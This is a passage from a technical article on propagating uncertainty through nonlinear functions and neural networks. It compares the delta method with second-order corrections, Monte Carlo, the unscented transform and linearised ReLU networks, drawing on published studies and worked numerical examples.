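| sin X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.432 |
| e^X | 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.102 | 0.103 |
| e^X | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.671 |
| X² | 0.3 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
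| X² | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(X) | 0.3 | 0 or 0.090 | 0 or 0.090 | 0 or 0.090 | 0.031 |
| ReLU(X) | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.341 |

The full correction works well at σ = 0.3 and badly at σ = 1. For the sine, the corrected variance is zero at σ = 1 and negative beyond that. The correction is therefore most useful for detecting when the approximation is unreliable. Adding it usually improves the answer when it is small compared with the first-order variance. If the two are similar in size, later terms probably matter too, and the calculation needs a different method.

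**Curvature.** The exponential steepens to the right faster than it flattens to the left. At σ = 1, the average of its square comes mostly from draws around two standard deviations above the mean, where the slope is about 7. The tangent uses the slope at the mean, which is 1, so it gives less than a quarter of the true variance.

**Saturation.** The sine stays between −1 and 1, but its linear approximation can go outside that range. Kuang and Lin (2026) note in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* that as σ grows, the exact variance tends to ½ while the first-order value grows without limit. The activation function tanh behaves similarly at mean 0. With σ = 1, its first-order variance is 1 and its true variance is 0.394.

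The delta method underestimates the output's spread on the flat part of tanh. For a pre-activation with mean 3 and σ = 1, it gives an output standard deviation of 0.010, but the true value is 0.086. Most of the true spread comes from the few draws that land on the steep part of the curve. Adding the second-order terms, including the one in f′f‴, raises the estimate only to 0.026.

ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1 and its derivative is undefined. Software usually returns 0 for the derivative there, so for a Gaussian input with mean zero and variance σ², the delta method gives an output variance of zero. Using a slope of 1 would give σ², about three times the exact value of (½ − 1/(2π))σ², which follows from formulas derived in a later section.

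When the mean is at the kink, making σ smaller doesn't help, because the exact variance is 0.341σ² at every σ. The delta method doesn't apply there, since it requires a derivative at the true value. The linear approximation becomes accurate as the mean moves away from the kink. With σ = 1, the true variance is 0.75, 0.96 and 0.998 at means of 1, 2 and 3, compared with a first-order value of 1. At a mean of −1, the first-order variance is 0 and the true variance is 0.068.

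The second-order correction to the mean, ½tr(HΣ), does not account for kinks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its Hessian H is zero almost everywhere, and so is the correction. For a single ReLU whose input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the actual shift in the mean is about 0.4σ.

For smooth functions, Kuang and Lin prove how quickly two Gaussian approximations to the whole output distribution improve as the input's spread σ shrinks. They measure the distance between two distributions as the largest difference between the averages of a test function under each, over all test functions whose first four derivatives never exceed 1 in size. If the propagated function also has four bounded derivatives, the Gaussian given by the tangent generally has an error of order σ², because it misses the shift in the mean. A Gaussian with the exact mean and covariance has an error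 of only order σ⁴. Halving σ therefore cuts the first error to about a quarter and the second to about a sixteenth.

### When the slope is zero

If a device measuring the height of a column of liquid is tilted by a small angle β from the vertical and reads l, the height is l cos β. The cosine has zero slope at β = 0, so under the first-order rule the tilt adds no uncertainty to the height. Bich uses this example from the GUM to illustrate the mean correction, which changes the estimate from l to l(1 − ½u²(β)), where u(β) is the standard uncertainty of the angle in radians. For a reading of 1,000 millimetres and an uncertainty of 1 degree, the correction is −0.15 millimetres. The usual second-order formula, which is accurate here because the first derivative is zero, gives a standard deviation of 0.22 millimetres.

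Bich and Pennecchi (2025), in *Amending an inconsistency in JCGM 100:2008 (GUM 1995 with minor corrections)*, study the function X₁² + X₂² as its slope increases from zero to a steep value. Both inputs have a standard uncertainty of 0.005, and X₂ has mean 0. The results below are in millionths.

| Mean of X₁ | First-order result | Second-order result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 ± 0 | 50 ± 50 |
| 0.010 | 100 ± 100 | 150 ± 112 |
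| 0.050 | 2,500 ± 500 | 2,550 ± 502 |

The second-order results agree with Monte Carlo and with the exact solution because the function is quadratic. In the last row, X₁ is ten standard deviations from zero, and the first-order uncertainty is almost right. The mean shift is still 50, but that is a tenth of the uncertainty.

The delta method has a second-order version for this situation. Suppose √n(Tₙ − θ) tends to a normal distribution with variance σ², f′(θ) = 0 and f″(θ) is not zero. The leading term of f(Tₙ) − f(θ) is then ½f″(θ)(Tₙ − θ)², which shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. Multiplying by n gives

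n(f(Tₙ) − f(θ)) → ½f″(θ)σ²χ²₁,

where χ²₁ is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. With several parameters the limit is ½ZᵀHZ, with Z normal with covariance Σ.

For example, p̂(1 − p̂) estimates the variance of one toss of a fair coin, where p̂ is the fraction of heads in n tosses. The slope of p(1 − p) at p = ½ is zero and the second derivative is −2, so the error is approximately distributed as −χ²₁/(4n). With 100 tosses, the estimate averages 0.2475 instead of 0.25 and has a standard deviation of about 0.0035. The estimate can never exceed 0.25, so its errors all have the same sign and the usual symmetric interval is the wrong shape.

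In practice p̂ rarely equals ½ exactly, so the first-order formula gives a small standard error that varies between samples, rather than zero. The same problem arises with a neural network's training loss, whose gradient with respect to the weights is zero at a minimum. The first-order formula therefore gives no effect of weight uncertainty on the loss, although the loss increases on average by about ½tr(HΣ), where H is the Hessian of the loss and Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights.

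### Reciprocals and ratios

Suppose X is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The slope of 1/x at 3 is −1/9, so the delta method gives 1/X a standard deviation of about 0.11. But 1/X has no finite variance, because X has a small but positive probability density at zero, and 1/x² grows so quickly near zero that its average diverges. The mean of 1/X doesn't exist either.

Monte Carlo reveals the problem here only when the number of draws is increased. Among 10,000 draws, the one nearest zero is typically about 0.01 away from it, and this single draw brings the sample standard deviation to roughly 1. With a million draws, the standard deviation is roughly 10.

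The variance of 1/X is infinite for every normal X, even one with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. For that X, the chance of a value below zero is less than 10⁻²³, so a simulation would almost certainly never produce one. The delta method's standard deviation of 0.01 describes the bulk of the distribution of 1/X well. If X can't physically come near zero, the variance is infinite only because the normal model's tail includes values that X can't take.

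An interval avoids the difficulty because it doesn't depend on how extreme the rare values are. JCGM (2008) recommends reporting an interval that contains the result with a stated probability, and notes that such an interval exists even for distributions with no mean or standard deviation. For the X with mean 3, the interval that leaves out 2.5 percent of the values of 1/X on each side runs from 0.20 to 0.94, whereas the first-order rule gives 0.12 to 0.55.

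For the ratio of two estimated quantities, the British statistician Edgar Fieller found a confidence interval that doesn't use a tangent. Let a and b be normally distributed estimates with variances v_a and v_b and covariance c, and let ρ be the true ratio. Then a − ρb is normal with mean zero and variance v_a − 2ρc + ρ²v_b. With 95 percent probability,

(a − ρb)² ≤ z²(v_a − 2ρc + ρ²v_b), where z = 1.96.

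Fieller's interval is the set of all ρ that satisfy this inequality. Collecting the powers of ρ turns it into an ordinary quadratic:

(b² − z²v_b)ρ² − 2(ab − z²c)ρ + (a² − z²v_a) ≤ 0.

If a = 6 and b = 3, with independent errors of standard deviation 1, Fieller's 95% interval for the ratio a/b runs from 1.05 to 5.93. The delta method gives 2 ± 1.46, or 0.54 to 3.46. Fieller's interval extends much higher because the true value of b could be well below 3, which would make the ratio large.

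If b is less than z standard deviations from zero, the coefficient of ρ² is negative and the set is unbounded. If the standard deviation of b in the example is raised to 2, the set contains every ratio above 0.78 or below −6.4. This is reasonable because the data don't establish even the sign of the denominator. The delta method still gives a finite interval in this case. Fieller's method has exact coverage when a and b are jointly normal with known variances, but the variance of a/b is still infinite.

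### Two quick tests

One way to test the linear approximation is to multiply the input covariance Σ by several factors, such as ¼, 1 and 4, and estimate the output variance by simulation at each. With one input, the first-order rule implies that the output variance divided by σ² equals f′² at every scale. With several inputs, it implies that the output variance divided by the scale factor equals JΣJᵀ, where Σ is the original covariance. For sin X at mean 0, the first-order ratio is 1, while the actual ratio is 0.990 at σ = 0.1, 0.915 at σ = 0.3 and 0.432 at σ = 1. A ratio that falls steadily to zero as σ shrinks suggests that the slope at the mean is zero.

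The ratio of output variance to σ² must both stay constant as σ changes and match the value that the Jacobian gives. For a ReLU at mean 0, the ratio is 0.341 at every scale, but the linear rule gives 0 or 1, depending on which slope is used at 0.

**Evaluate the function a few standard deviations out.** With one input, compare f(μ ± 2σ) with f(μ) ± 2f′σ. With many inputs, a useful direction is ΣJᵀ, which the reverse-mode pass has nearly computed already. Among all the input deviations that would change the tangent's output by k standard deviations, the most probable one is

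kΣJᵀ/√(JΣJᵀ).

For the two-unit network and k = 2, this changes x₁ by 0.131 and x₂ by 0.393. The tangent gives 1.183 in this direction and −0.259 in the opposite direction, while the network gives 1.124 and −0.300.

Both outputs lie below the tangent, by 0.059 and 0.042, which shows the downward curvature that lowers the mean. The gap between them is 1.425, 1.2 percent smaller than the tangent's 1.442, and the actual standard deviation is 0.8 percent smaller than the first-order value. The two extra runs therefore give a fair idea of the errors in both the mean and the standard deviation. However, they can miss curvature in other directions, and where the slope is zero the formula gives no direction to move in. Moving along each column of L, where Σ = LLᵀ, covers more cases but takes two runs per column.

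### Monte Carlo and the GUM's validation test

Supplement 1 to the GUM gives a more formal test. JCGM published it for cases where the tangent is doubtful, and it replaces the tangent with Monte Carlo:

1. Draw M sets of inputs from their joint distribution.
2. Run the model on each set.
3. Take the average of the M outputs as the estimate and their standard deviation as its uncertainty.
4. Sort the outputs and read off the limits of a 95 percent interval.

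Monte Carlo simulation needs no derivatives. To estimate the output's mean and standard deviation, it requires only that the model be continuous near the input estimates, that the output's mean and variance exist, and that the number of trials, M, be large enough. The linear approximation needs continuous first derivatives and negligible higher-order terms. JCGM observes that checking those conditions is usually much harder than running the simulation, if suitable software is available.

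Monte Carlo has sampling error instead of linearization error. The relative standard error of a variance estimated from M independent draws is about √((κ − 1)/M), where the kurtosis κ is the average fourth power of the output's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. A Gaussian output has κ = 3, so 10,000 draws give a relative standard error of about 1.4 percent for the variance and 0.7 percent for the standard deviation. Outputs with long tails need more draws for the same accuracy. For e^X with X Gaussian and σ = 1, κ is about 114, and 10,000 draws give the variance a relative standard error of about 11 percent.

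In the two-unit network, the first-order variance is 1.6 percent too high, a difference barely detectable with 10,000 draws. Evaluating the tangent approximation on the same draws as the network makes the comparison more precise, because the two sample variances share most of their random error.

JCGM's validation test compares the limits of two intervals, one from the tangent and one from Monte Carlo. The corresponding limits must agree to within a tolerance δ, half a unit in the last meaningful digit of the standard uncertainty. In the wind example with a sensor uncertainty of 0.5, the power has an uncertainty of 90 watts, so δ is 5 watts if only the 9 is meaningful and 0.5 watts if both digits are.

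The first-order interval is 600 ± 176 watts, or 424 to 776, while the exact interval is 440 to 794. The limits differ by 17 and 18 watts, so the first-order rule fails the test even at one significant digit, although its standard deviation is right to within half a percent. Adding the mean shift of 4.5 watts still leaves gaps of 12 and 13 watts, because the power's distribution is skewed and the rule assumes symmetry. A better sensor, with an uncertainty of 0.1, reduces both gaps to 0.7 watts and the power's uncertainty to 18 watts, so the rule passes at one digit and narrowly fails at two.

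The comparison is only meaningful if the simulation is more precise than δ. JCGM runs the simulation in blocks of 10,000 draws for a 95 percent interval, and calculates the estimate, the uncertainty and the two interval limits from each block. The simulation stops when twice the standard error of each averaged result is below the required tolerance. For validation that tolerance is δ/5, which takes about 25 times as many draws as δ would. In the wind example, one meaningful digit needs roughly 340,000 draws and two digits need roughly 34 million. Most of these draws are needed to make the interval limits precise enough, since few draws fall near them.

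If the model is too slow for so many runs, JCGM suggests using 50 or 100 draws and assuming that the output is Gaussian. The standard deviation is then uncertain by 7 to 10 percent and the interval ignores any skew, but the result still reflects the model's nonlinearity. This is reasonable when the other tests suggest that the linear approximation is off by much more than 10 percent.

### The unscented transform

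The unscented transform replaces random draws with a few carefully placed points. Engineers developed it in the 1990s for Kalman filters, which track a moving object or other changing system from noisy measurements and must propagate a covariance at every step. For n inputs it uses 2n + 1 points, called sigma points. In the two-unit network it works as follows, in its original version with a single parameter κ (unrelated to the kurtosis):

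1. Factor the covariance as Σ = LLᵀ. The columns of L are (0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0.173).
2. Place one point at the mean, and two points on opposite sides of it along each column, at √(n + κ) times the column. A common choice for Gaussian inputs is n + κ = 3, so the offsets here are ±(0.173, 0.173) and ±(0, 0.3).
3. Run the network at all five points. The outputs are 0.462 at the mean, then 0.820 and 0.009, then 0.946 and 0.009.
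4. Give the central point a weight of κ/(n + κ) = 1/3 and every other point a weight of 1/(2(n + κ)) = 1/6. With these weights, the five points have exactly the mean and covariance of the inputs.
5. Take the weighted mean and variance of the outputs.

The result is a mean of 0.451 and a standard deviation of 0.3587. The exact values are 0.452 and 0.3575, and the tangent gave 0.462 and 0.3604, so four extra runs removed nearly all of the error in the mean and more than half of the error in the standard deviation.

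The version in most current software has three parameters, α, β and κ. Hendeby and Gustafsson list the recommended settings as α = 0.001, β = 2 and κ = 0, which put the points extremely close to the mean. The next table shows the results of both versions for a standard normal X.

| Function | Exact variance | Points at ±1.73 | Points at ±0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin X | 0.432 | 0.325 | 1.000 |
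| e^X | 4.67 | 3.31 | 1.50 |
| X² | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(X) | 0.341 | 0.417 | 500,000 |

Because the points are so close together, the transform effectively estimates f′ and f″ numerically, and for a smooth function of one input it reproduces the usual second-order formula. It fails at a kink because the estimate of f″ divides a small change in slope by a much smaller distance. For the ReLU, it gives a mean of 500 and a variance of half a million. In Kuang and Lin's tests on random networks with large input variance, the newer version typically had larger errors than both the original version and the tangent approximation.

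Widely spaced points also fail for some functions. In Kuang and Lin's example, the function is sin(πX/a) and the sigma points are −a, 0 and a. The function is zero at all three points, so the transform gives a variance of zero, but the true variance is 0.499 when a = 1.73.

The unscented transform can also fail on functions that don't oscillate. For independent standard normal inputs, the product X₁X₂ has variance 1, but the transform estimates 0 because every sigma point lies on a coordinate axis, where the product is zero. Hendeby and Gustafsson test X₁² + X₂², whose variance is 4. The transform gives 8 with the recommended settings and 2 in its original version with n + κ = 3.

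The newer version gives 8 because it squares the total mean shift, (1 + 1)² = 4, and doubles it. The correct calculation squares each input's shift separately, 1² + 1² = 2, and doubles the sum to get 4. For a sum of n squared inputs, the transform therefore overstates the variance by a factor of n. For X₁² − X₂², the shifts cancel, and the transform returns about four millionths instead of 4.

Stirling interpolation avoids this error. *A software framework for stochastic model predictive control of nonlinear continuous-time systems* (Landgraf, Völz and Graichen, 2024) includes it among several propagation methods in its control software. The method evaluates the function at similar points, estimates a slope and a curvature along each column of L, and adds the squares of the curvature terms one column at a time. It gives the correct variance of 4 for both the sum and the difference of squares,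 but it still gives zero variance for the product.

The original transform also becomes harder to use as the number of inputs grows. With 1,000 inputs, keeping n + κ = 3 requires κ = −997, which gives the central point a weight of −332. Hendeby and Gustafsson warn that using the same weights for the mean and the covariance can then make the calculated covariance negative. Setting κ = 0 removes the negative weight but puts the points about 32 standard deviations from the mean, where a network may behave very differently than it does near the actual inputs. Both choices take 2,001 runs. The same number of random draws would estimate the variance of a roughly Gaussian output to within about 3 percent, whatever the number of inputs.

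## Noisy inputs passed through a linearised network

A ReLU unit either passes its pre-activation on unchanged or outputs zero. To linearise a ReLU network at one input, we hold every unit in the state it has at that input, on or off, regardless of the noise. The network is then a chain of weighted sums, and its Jacobian is the product of its weight matrices with the rows for "off" units set to zero.

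In a ReLU network, inputs that activate the same set of units form a region, and the network is exactly linear within it. First-order propagation is therefore exact as long as the noise never moves the input across the region's boundary, where some unit's pre-activation reaches zero. The same holds for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope, often 0.01, instead of setting them to zero.

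For example, replace tanh with ReLU in the two-unit network of the earlier sections:

y = 2 ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At the means, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0, both pre-activations are 0.5, so both units are on. While both stay on, the network reduces to y = x₁ + 2x₂, and its Jacobian is (1, 2). If the error in x₁ can't exceed 0.2 and the error in x₂ can't exceed 0.25, both pre-activations stay positive, and J Σ Jᵀ gives the exact variance whatever the distribution of the errors.

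Gaussian errors have no such limit. With the earlier standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 and correlation of 0.5, each pre-activation has a standard deviation of 0.173, so zero is 2.9 standard deviations away. The table shows the effect of scaling all the noise by the same factor.

| Noise | Draws that leave the region | First-order standard deviation | Exact standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 0.4% | 0.458 | 0.457 |
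| × 2 | 15% | 0.917 | 0.855 |
| × 4 | 46% | 1.833 | 1.446 |

A network with a smooth activation such as tanh is curved everywhere, so the tangent is never exact. At the original noise level, the first-order standard deviation was 0.8 percent too high for the tanh network and 0.2 percent too high for the ReLU network. Halving the noise only reduces the tanh error to about a quarter. The ReLU error nearly vanishes, because the boundary is then 5.8 standard deviations away.

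*A Stochastic Polynomial Expansion for Uncertainty Propagation Through Networks* (Zhang and Ching, 2025) adds higher-order terms for seven common activation functions and needs about as much computation as linearisation.

A network with thousands of units nearly always has some pre-activations close to zero, so even modest noise will switch a few units, and the tangent is rarely exact. Its accuracy depends on how many units switch and how much each one affects the output, and has to be measured on real networks.

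### Treating layers as time steps

Engineers had a procedure for such chains long before deep learning. The extended Kalman filter predicts a system's next state with a linearised model, then corrects the prediction with a new measurement. Titensky, Jananthan and Kepner (2018), in *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Networks Using Extended Kalman Filtering*, treated the layers of a ReLU network as the time steps. No measurements arrive between layers, so only the prediction step remains:

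new Σ = F Σ Fᵀ + Q.

Here F is the Jacobian of one layer and Q accounts for the network's own errors. If Q is zero, applying this step to each layer in turn gives J Σ Jᵀ for the whole network, by the chain rule.

They tested it on a network with five hidden layers of 256 units, which classified handwritten digits with 92.8 percent accuracy. They added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each of the 784 pixels in one image of a 9, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. With Q set to zero, the output standard deviations were very similar to those from 5,000 Monte Carlo draws. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only one image at one noise level.

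The Q term is harder to justify. Titensky and colleagues estimated it from the covariance of each layer's activations over 10,000 other images. Much of that covariance reflects the differences between a 3 and a 9, which the network needs to classify them, so it isn't a measure of model error. Q also outweighed the input noise so heavily that six different noise levels gave almost identical output uncertainties.

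Jungmann, Poray and Kumar (2025), in *Analytical Uncertainty Propagation in Neural Networks*, took the error propagation used in physics and engineering and applied it to neural networks for regression and image classification in the semiconductor industry. Their method needs only the trained weights and biases. They describe its results as provably correct, but it linearises the network in its input, so for ReLU units it is exact only within a region where the network is linear.

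### Stable distributions and an optimality result

Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, gave a reason to prefer the tangent at a ReLU even when the noise crosses the kink. No Gaussian, including the limiting case with all its probability at one point, is closer to the true output distribution of a single ReLU than the Gaussian given by the tangent. Closeness here is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

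The proof compares the probability at zero. If the input is Gaussian with a positive mean, it is negative with some probability p less than one half. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so its output is exactly zero with probability p and otherwise equals the input.

- Any Gaussian with some spread gives zero probability to the single value 0, so its distance from the true output is at least p.
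- The tangent leaves the input's Gaussian unchanged. It matches the true output everywhere above zero, so its distance is exactly p.
- A Gaussian concentrated at zero has a distance of 1 − p, which is larger.

If the mean is negative, p exceeds one half and the comparison reverses. The best choice is then to put all the probability at zero, as the tangent does.

This result does not guarantee the right variance, because total variation distance measures how much probability is in the wrong place, not how far away it is. For an input mean just below zero, the optimal Gaussian has zero variance, although the output's true standard deviation is 0.58σ. The theorem also covers only one unit, so Petersen and colleagues tested whole networks by experiment.

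They trained ReLU networks with 100 units per layer to identify iris species from four measurements of the flower. They added Gaussian noise to the measurements and compared the predicted output distribution with a million Monte Carlo draws. The main competing method was DVIA, an approximate form of moment matching that keeps the correlations between units. The table gives the overlap (1 minus the total variation distance) between the predicted and true distributions, averaged over ten networks.

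| ReLU layers | Tangent, σ = 0.1 | DVIA, σ = 0.1 | Tangent, σ = 1 | DVIA, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| 4 | 0.979 | 0.972 | 0.875 | 0.852 |
| 9 | 0.955 | 0.929 | 0.839 | 0.780 |
| 24 | 0.924 | 0.832 | 0.759 | 0.624 |

The tangent overlaps the true distribution more than DVIA does in all but the shallowest networks, but overlap favours the tangent. With four ReLU layers and σ = 1, a Gaussian fitted to 1,000 simulated outputs has nearly the right mean and covariance, yet its overlap is only 0.793, compared with 0.875 for the tangent. By Wasserstein distance, which unlike overlap accounts for how far probability has to move, the tangent and DVIA are about equal.

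The standard deviations are a more direct test of first-order propagation. In the networks with four ReLU layers, the tangent gave standard deviations within 1 percent of the true values at σ = 0.1 and within 8 percent at σ = 1. At σ = 10, which is larger than the flower measurements, they were about twice the true values, while DVIA's were about 40 percent too low. Moment matching under the independence assumption gave standard deviations below 4 percent of the true values at every noise level.

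GELU and SiLU, which are smooth relatives of ReLU, did worse than ReLU in deep networks. With one layer and σ = 0.1, all three had an overlap of about 0.99. With six layers, the overlap was 0.973 for ReLU, 0.926 for GELU and 0.915 for SiLU. At σ = 1 the gap nearly disappeared, with all three between 0.82 and 0.85, presumably because many ReLU units were switching on or off.

**Heavy-tailed noise.** A family of distributions is stable if rescaling its members, or adding independent ones, gives another member of the family. Gaussian distributions are stable, and so are Cauchy distributions, whose tails are so heavy that they have no mean or variance. A Cauchy distribution is described by a location and a scale γ, with half of its values within γ of the location. Moment matching can't handle Cauchy noise because it needs a mean and variance. Linearisation can, because a linearised network only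 rescales and adds its inputs, so independent Cauchy noise in the inputs gives Cauchy noise in the output.

For independent Cauchy errors, the output scale is the sum of the input scales, each multiplied by the absolute value of its derivative. In the two-unit ReLU network, input scales of 0.1 and 0.2 give an output scale of 1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.5. Independent Gaussian errors with those standard deviations would give an output standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.4²) = 0.41. The theorem about a single ReLU also holds for Cauchy noise, but its heavier tails cause crossings much more often than Gaussian noise does. About 12 percent of draws would switch off the first unit and 17 percent the second.

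Petersen and colleagues used Cauchy distributions to decide when to reject a digit classifier's predictions. Half of their test images were letters, which the classifier always got wrong. They ranked the predictions by confidence and averaged the error rate over every possible cut-off. A perfect ranking would give 12.5 percent. An ordinary confidence score gave 21.4 percent, a Gaussian score based on the propagated covariance gave 20.4 percent, and a Cauchy score gave 19.2 percent.

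**Computation time compared with moment matching.** Linearisation needs no covariance matrices for the hidden layers, only the forward or reverse passes described earlier. DVIA carries a full covariance matrix through every layer, and for a small convolutional network a single pass would have taken 12,500 times as long as an ordinary one. Petersen and colleagues timed the other methods over one round of training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

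| Network | Ordinary training | Moment matching, independence assumption | Tangent, independence assumption | Tangent, full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-layer convolutional | 6.3 s | 6.3 s | 6.3 s | 20.8 s |
| ResNet-18 | 9.9 s | 30.7 s | 28.5 s | 251 s |

They also compared predicted and simulated class probabilities under pixel noise on ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier. At σ = 0.01, the total variation distance was 0.0007 for the tangent with full covariance and 0.021 for moment matching under the independence assumption. At σ = 0.1, the two were much closer, at 0.037 and 0.044. The tangent also keeps the network's ordinary prediction as the mean, so it can be applied to an already trained network. DVIA is itself an approximation, so these results don't show how the tangent compares with exact moment matching, which Kuang and Lin tested on random networks in 2026.

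### Does depth make the tangent more accurate?

Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, concluded that linearisation works well for leaky-ReLU networks even under large perturbations, and works best when the networks are deep. Depth appeared to have the opposite effect in the iris experiments, so the argument needs closer examination.

They trained networks with 1, 5 and 20 layers of 64 units to imitate either a linear or a nonlinear operator. An operator takes one function as input and returns another, and each function was represented by its values at 31 points. They added independent noise, uniform between −β and β, to the value of a fixed input function at each point, and compared the linearised network's predictions with 100,000 Monte Carlo draws.

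For the linear operator, the predicted distributions agreed closely with the simulated ones even at β = 2. For the nonlinear operator, the simulated distributions became somewhat lopsided and heavier in the tails once β reached 1. The predicted moments remained accurate, and at β = 1.5 the ten reported correlations between outputs were each off by at most 0.05.

Diamzon and Venturi explain this through the error at each unit. If the noise doesn't change the sign of a unit's pre-activation, the linearisation of that unit is exact. If it does, the error is 0.99 times the distance by which the pre-activation passes zero. Even a large perturbation therefore causes a small error if it moves the pre-activation only slightly past zero. They also simulated the error in the output and found that it became more concentrated around zero as they added layers.

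However, the quantity they simulated contains only the errors made in the last layer. Their recursion adds the errors of earlier layers to the perturbation that enters the last layer, so it treats them as part of the signal. A network with one unit in each of two layers shows the difference:

y = φ(φ(x) + 1),

where φ is the leaky ReLU. If the mean of x is 0.1, both units have positive pre-activations and the tangent is y = x + 1. For a draw of x = −0.5, the inner unit outputs −0.005 and the network gives 0.995, while the tangent gives 0.5. The total error is 0.495. The outer unit never changes sign, so the last-layer error is zero.

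To find the total error, we multiply each layer's error by the Jacobians of all later layers and add the results. These contributions may cancel, shrink or grow on the way to the output, so a smaller error in the last layer doesn't guarantee a smaller total error.

Comparing whole output distributions avoids this problem. Diamzon and Venturi made this comparison and found that the results did not depend on the number of layers in their networks. One likely reason is that all the networks approximated the same operators. A network that approximates a linear operator well is nearly linear whatever its depth, and the nonlinear operator is only quadratic in the input function.

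In the iris networks, the overlap fell steadily with depth, even with leaky ReLU. With a negative slope of 0.1 and σ = 1, it fell from 0.962 with one layer to 0.857 with six. Those networks were classifiers, whose outputs may bend sharply between classes, and overlap is a stricter test than a comparison of correlations. The accuracy that Diamzon and Venturi found is good evidence for smooth regression problems like theirs, but it doesn't support treating depth as a reason to trust the tangent in other networks.

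### Networks that receive their own predictions

Running a forecasting network on its own predictions for 500 steps is like running a network 500 times as deep, except that every step uses the same weights. In 2026, Adams and Venturi extended the leaky-ReLU method to this case, allowing for uncertainty in both the starting state and the weights. Each step of their recursion runs the network at the current mean state and mean weights to get the new mean state, then applies the joint formula and the cross-covariance update given earlier.

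Both Jacobians must be recalculated at every step because the mean state changes, but Σ_θ stays the same because the weights, though uncertain, do not change during a forecast.

Errors accumulate quickly in a recursion with a single state, a single weight, and constant derivatives J_x = 1.1 and J_θ = 1. Over T steps, the recursion multiplies an error in the starting state by 1.1ᵀ and an error in the weight by 1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1ᵀ⁻¹. At 50 steps these factors are 117 and 1,164. A starting error with a standard deviation of 0.001 therefore contributes 0.117, and a weight error with a standard deviation of 0.0001 contributes almost as much, 0.116.

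This example is linear, so the recursion is exact. In a nonlinear system, the first-order estimate of the uncertainty can grow without limit even if the states stay bounded. Suppose each step replaces x with 2 tanh(x), starting from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The slope at 0 is 2, so the first-order standard deviation doubles at every step. After five steps it is 0.32, about 3 percent too high. After ten steps it is 10.24, although 2 tanh(x) always lies between −2 and 2.

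Chaotic systems behave similarly, since they move nearby states apart but keep them in a limited region. Adams and Venturi first tested the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection in which small errors grow about a hundredfold in 5.1 units of time. Their network advanced the system by 0.01 units per step. The recursion with one mean and covariance overestimated the variance, then became unstable at a time of about 2, or 200 steps. Starting from a mixture of 10 to 20 Gaussians improved the results only slightly.

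To address this, they periodically redrew the cloud of points, as described earlier. With 1,000 points redrawn every 20 steps, this method closely matched the mean and covariance of 3,000 Monte Carlo runs up to a time of about 5. Any interval from about 10 to 50 steps worked about equally well, and 100 points were enough.

Adams and Venturi's second test was the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of chaotic waves, which they represented by 200 variables and a network with about 300,000 weights. With 100 points, the cross-covariances alone took 48 gigabytes, and a forecast of 500 steps took about 13 hours, compared with 2 minutes for the Lorenz system. The method followed the mean accurately and captured the early growth of the variance. But the forecast covered only 10 units of time, and errors in this system take about 42 units to grow a hundredfold, so the test provides little evidence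 about longer forecasts. When they dropped the cross-covariance to save memory, the predicted variance was much too small.

Monte Carlo is hard to improve on here. Running 3,000 draws through this network for 500 steps takes about a trillion operations, which a modern processor can do in a minute or so. To be worth using, linearisation would have to provide something that sampling doesn't, such as a formula for the covariance that an optimiser can differentiate.

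Linearised networks can also be used in safety checks. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) developed a filter that checks the actions of a learning system, such as a robot, and replaces any that could lead to a forbidden state. The filter predicts an ellipsoid that should contain every state the system could reach, and uses the Jacobian of a learned model to move the ellipsoid forward one step at a time. They warn that the linearisation error makes the ellipsoid systematically too small. Because the ellipsoid must contain every reachable state, it has to allow for the largest linearisation error, whereas linearisation can make a variance either too large or too small.

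Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore enlarge the ellipsoid at every step to allow for the linearisation error. With noise of constant size and no feedback controller, the allowance is ½ℓr², where r is the ellipsoid's largest radius and ℓ limits how fast the Jacobian can change. For the function 2 tanh(x), ℓ is 1.54, so the allowance is 0.008 for a radius of 0.1 and 0.77 for a radius of 1. Each allowance also increases the radius at the next step, so the guarantee is useful only while the uncertainty stays small. It also requires smooth dynamics, because no finite ℓ exists where the slope jumps, as it does at the kink of a ReLU.

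## Error bars from uncertain weights

A network trained on a different sample of the same size would have different weights and make different predictions. First-order propagation turns this weight uncertainty into an error bar for each prediction. For a network with one output, let g be the column vector of the output's derivatives with respect to the weights, and let C be the covariance matrix of the weights (Σ_θ in the joint formula). The variance of the prediction is approximately gᵀCg.

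Automatic differentiation gives the gradient g, but the we ​ights' covariance matrix C is harder to find. Weights can't be measured repeatedly the way wind speed can, so C has to come from the training data and a model of the noise in that data.

### Deriving the covariance from the training data

Suppose each of N training targets yₙ equals f(xₙ, θ*) plus independent noise of variance σ², where θ* is the vector of true weights. Training finds the weights θ̂ with the smallest sum of squared errors. Let Z be the matrix whose nth row, zₙᵀ, holds the derivatives of the output at xₙ with respect to the weights. Near θ*, the tangent approximation is

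f(xₙ, θ) ≈ f(xₙ, θ*) + zₙᵀ(θ − θ*).

Fitting the right-hand side to the data is ordinary linear regression, so

θ̂ − θ* ≈ (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀε,

where ε is the column of noise values. The error in the weights is therefore a linear function of the noise, whose covariance is σ²I. Applying J Σ Jᵀ gives

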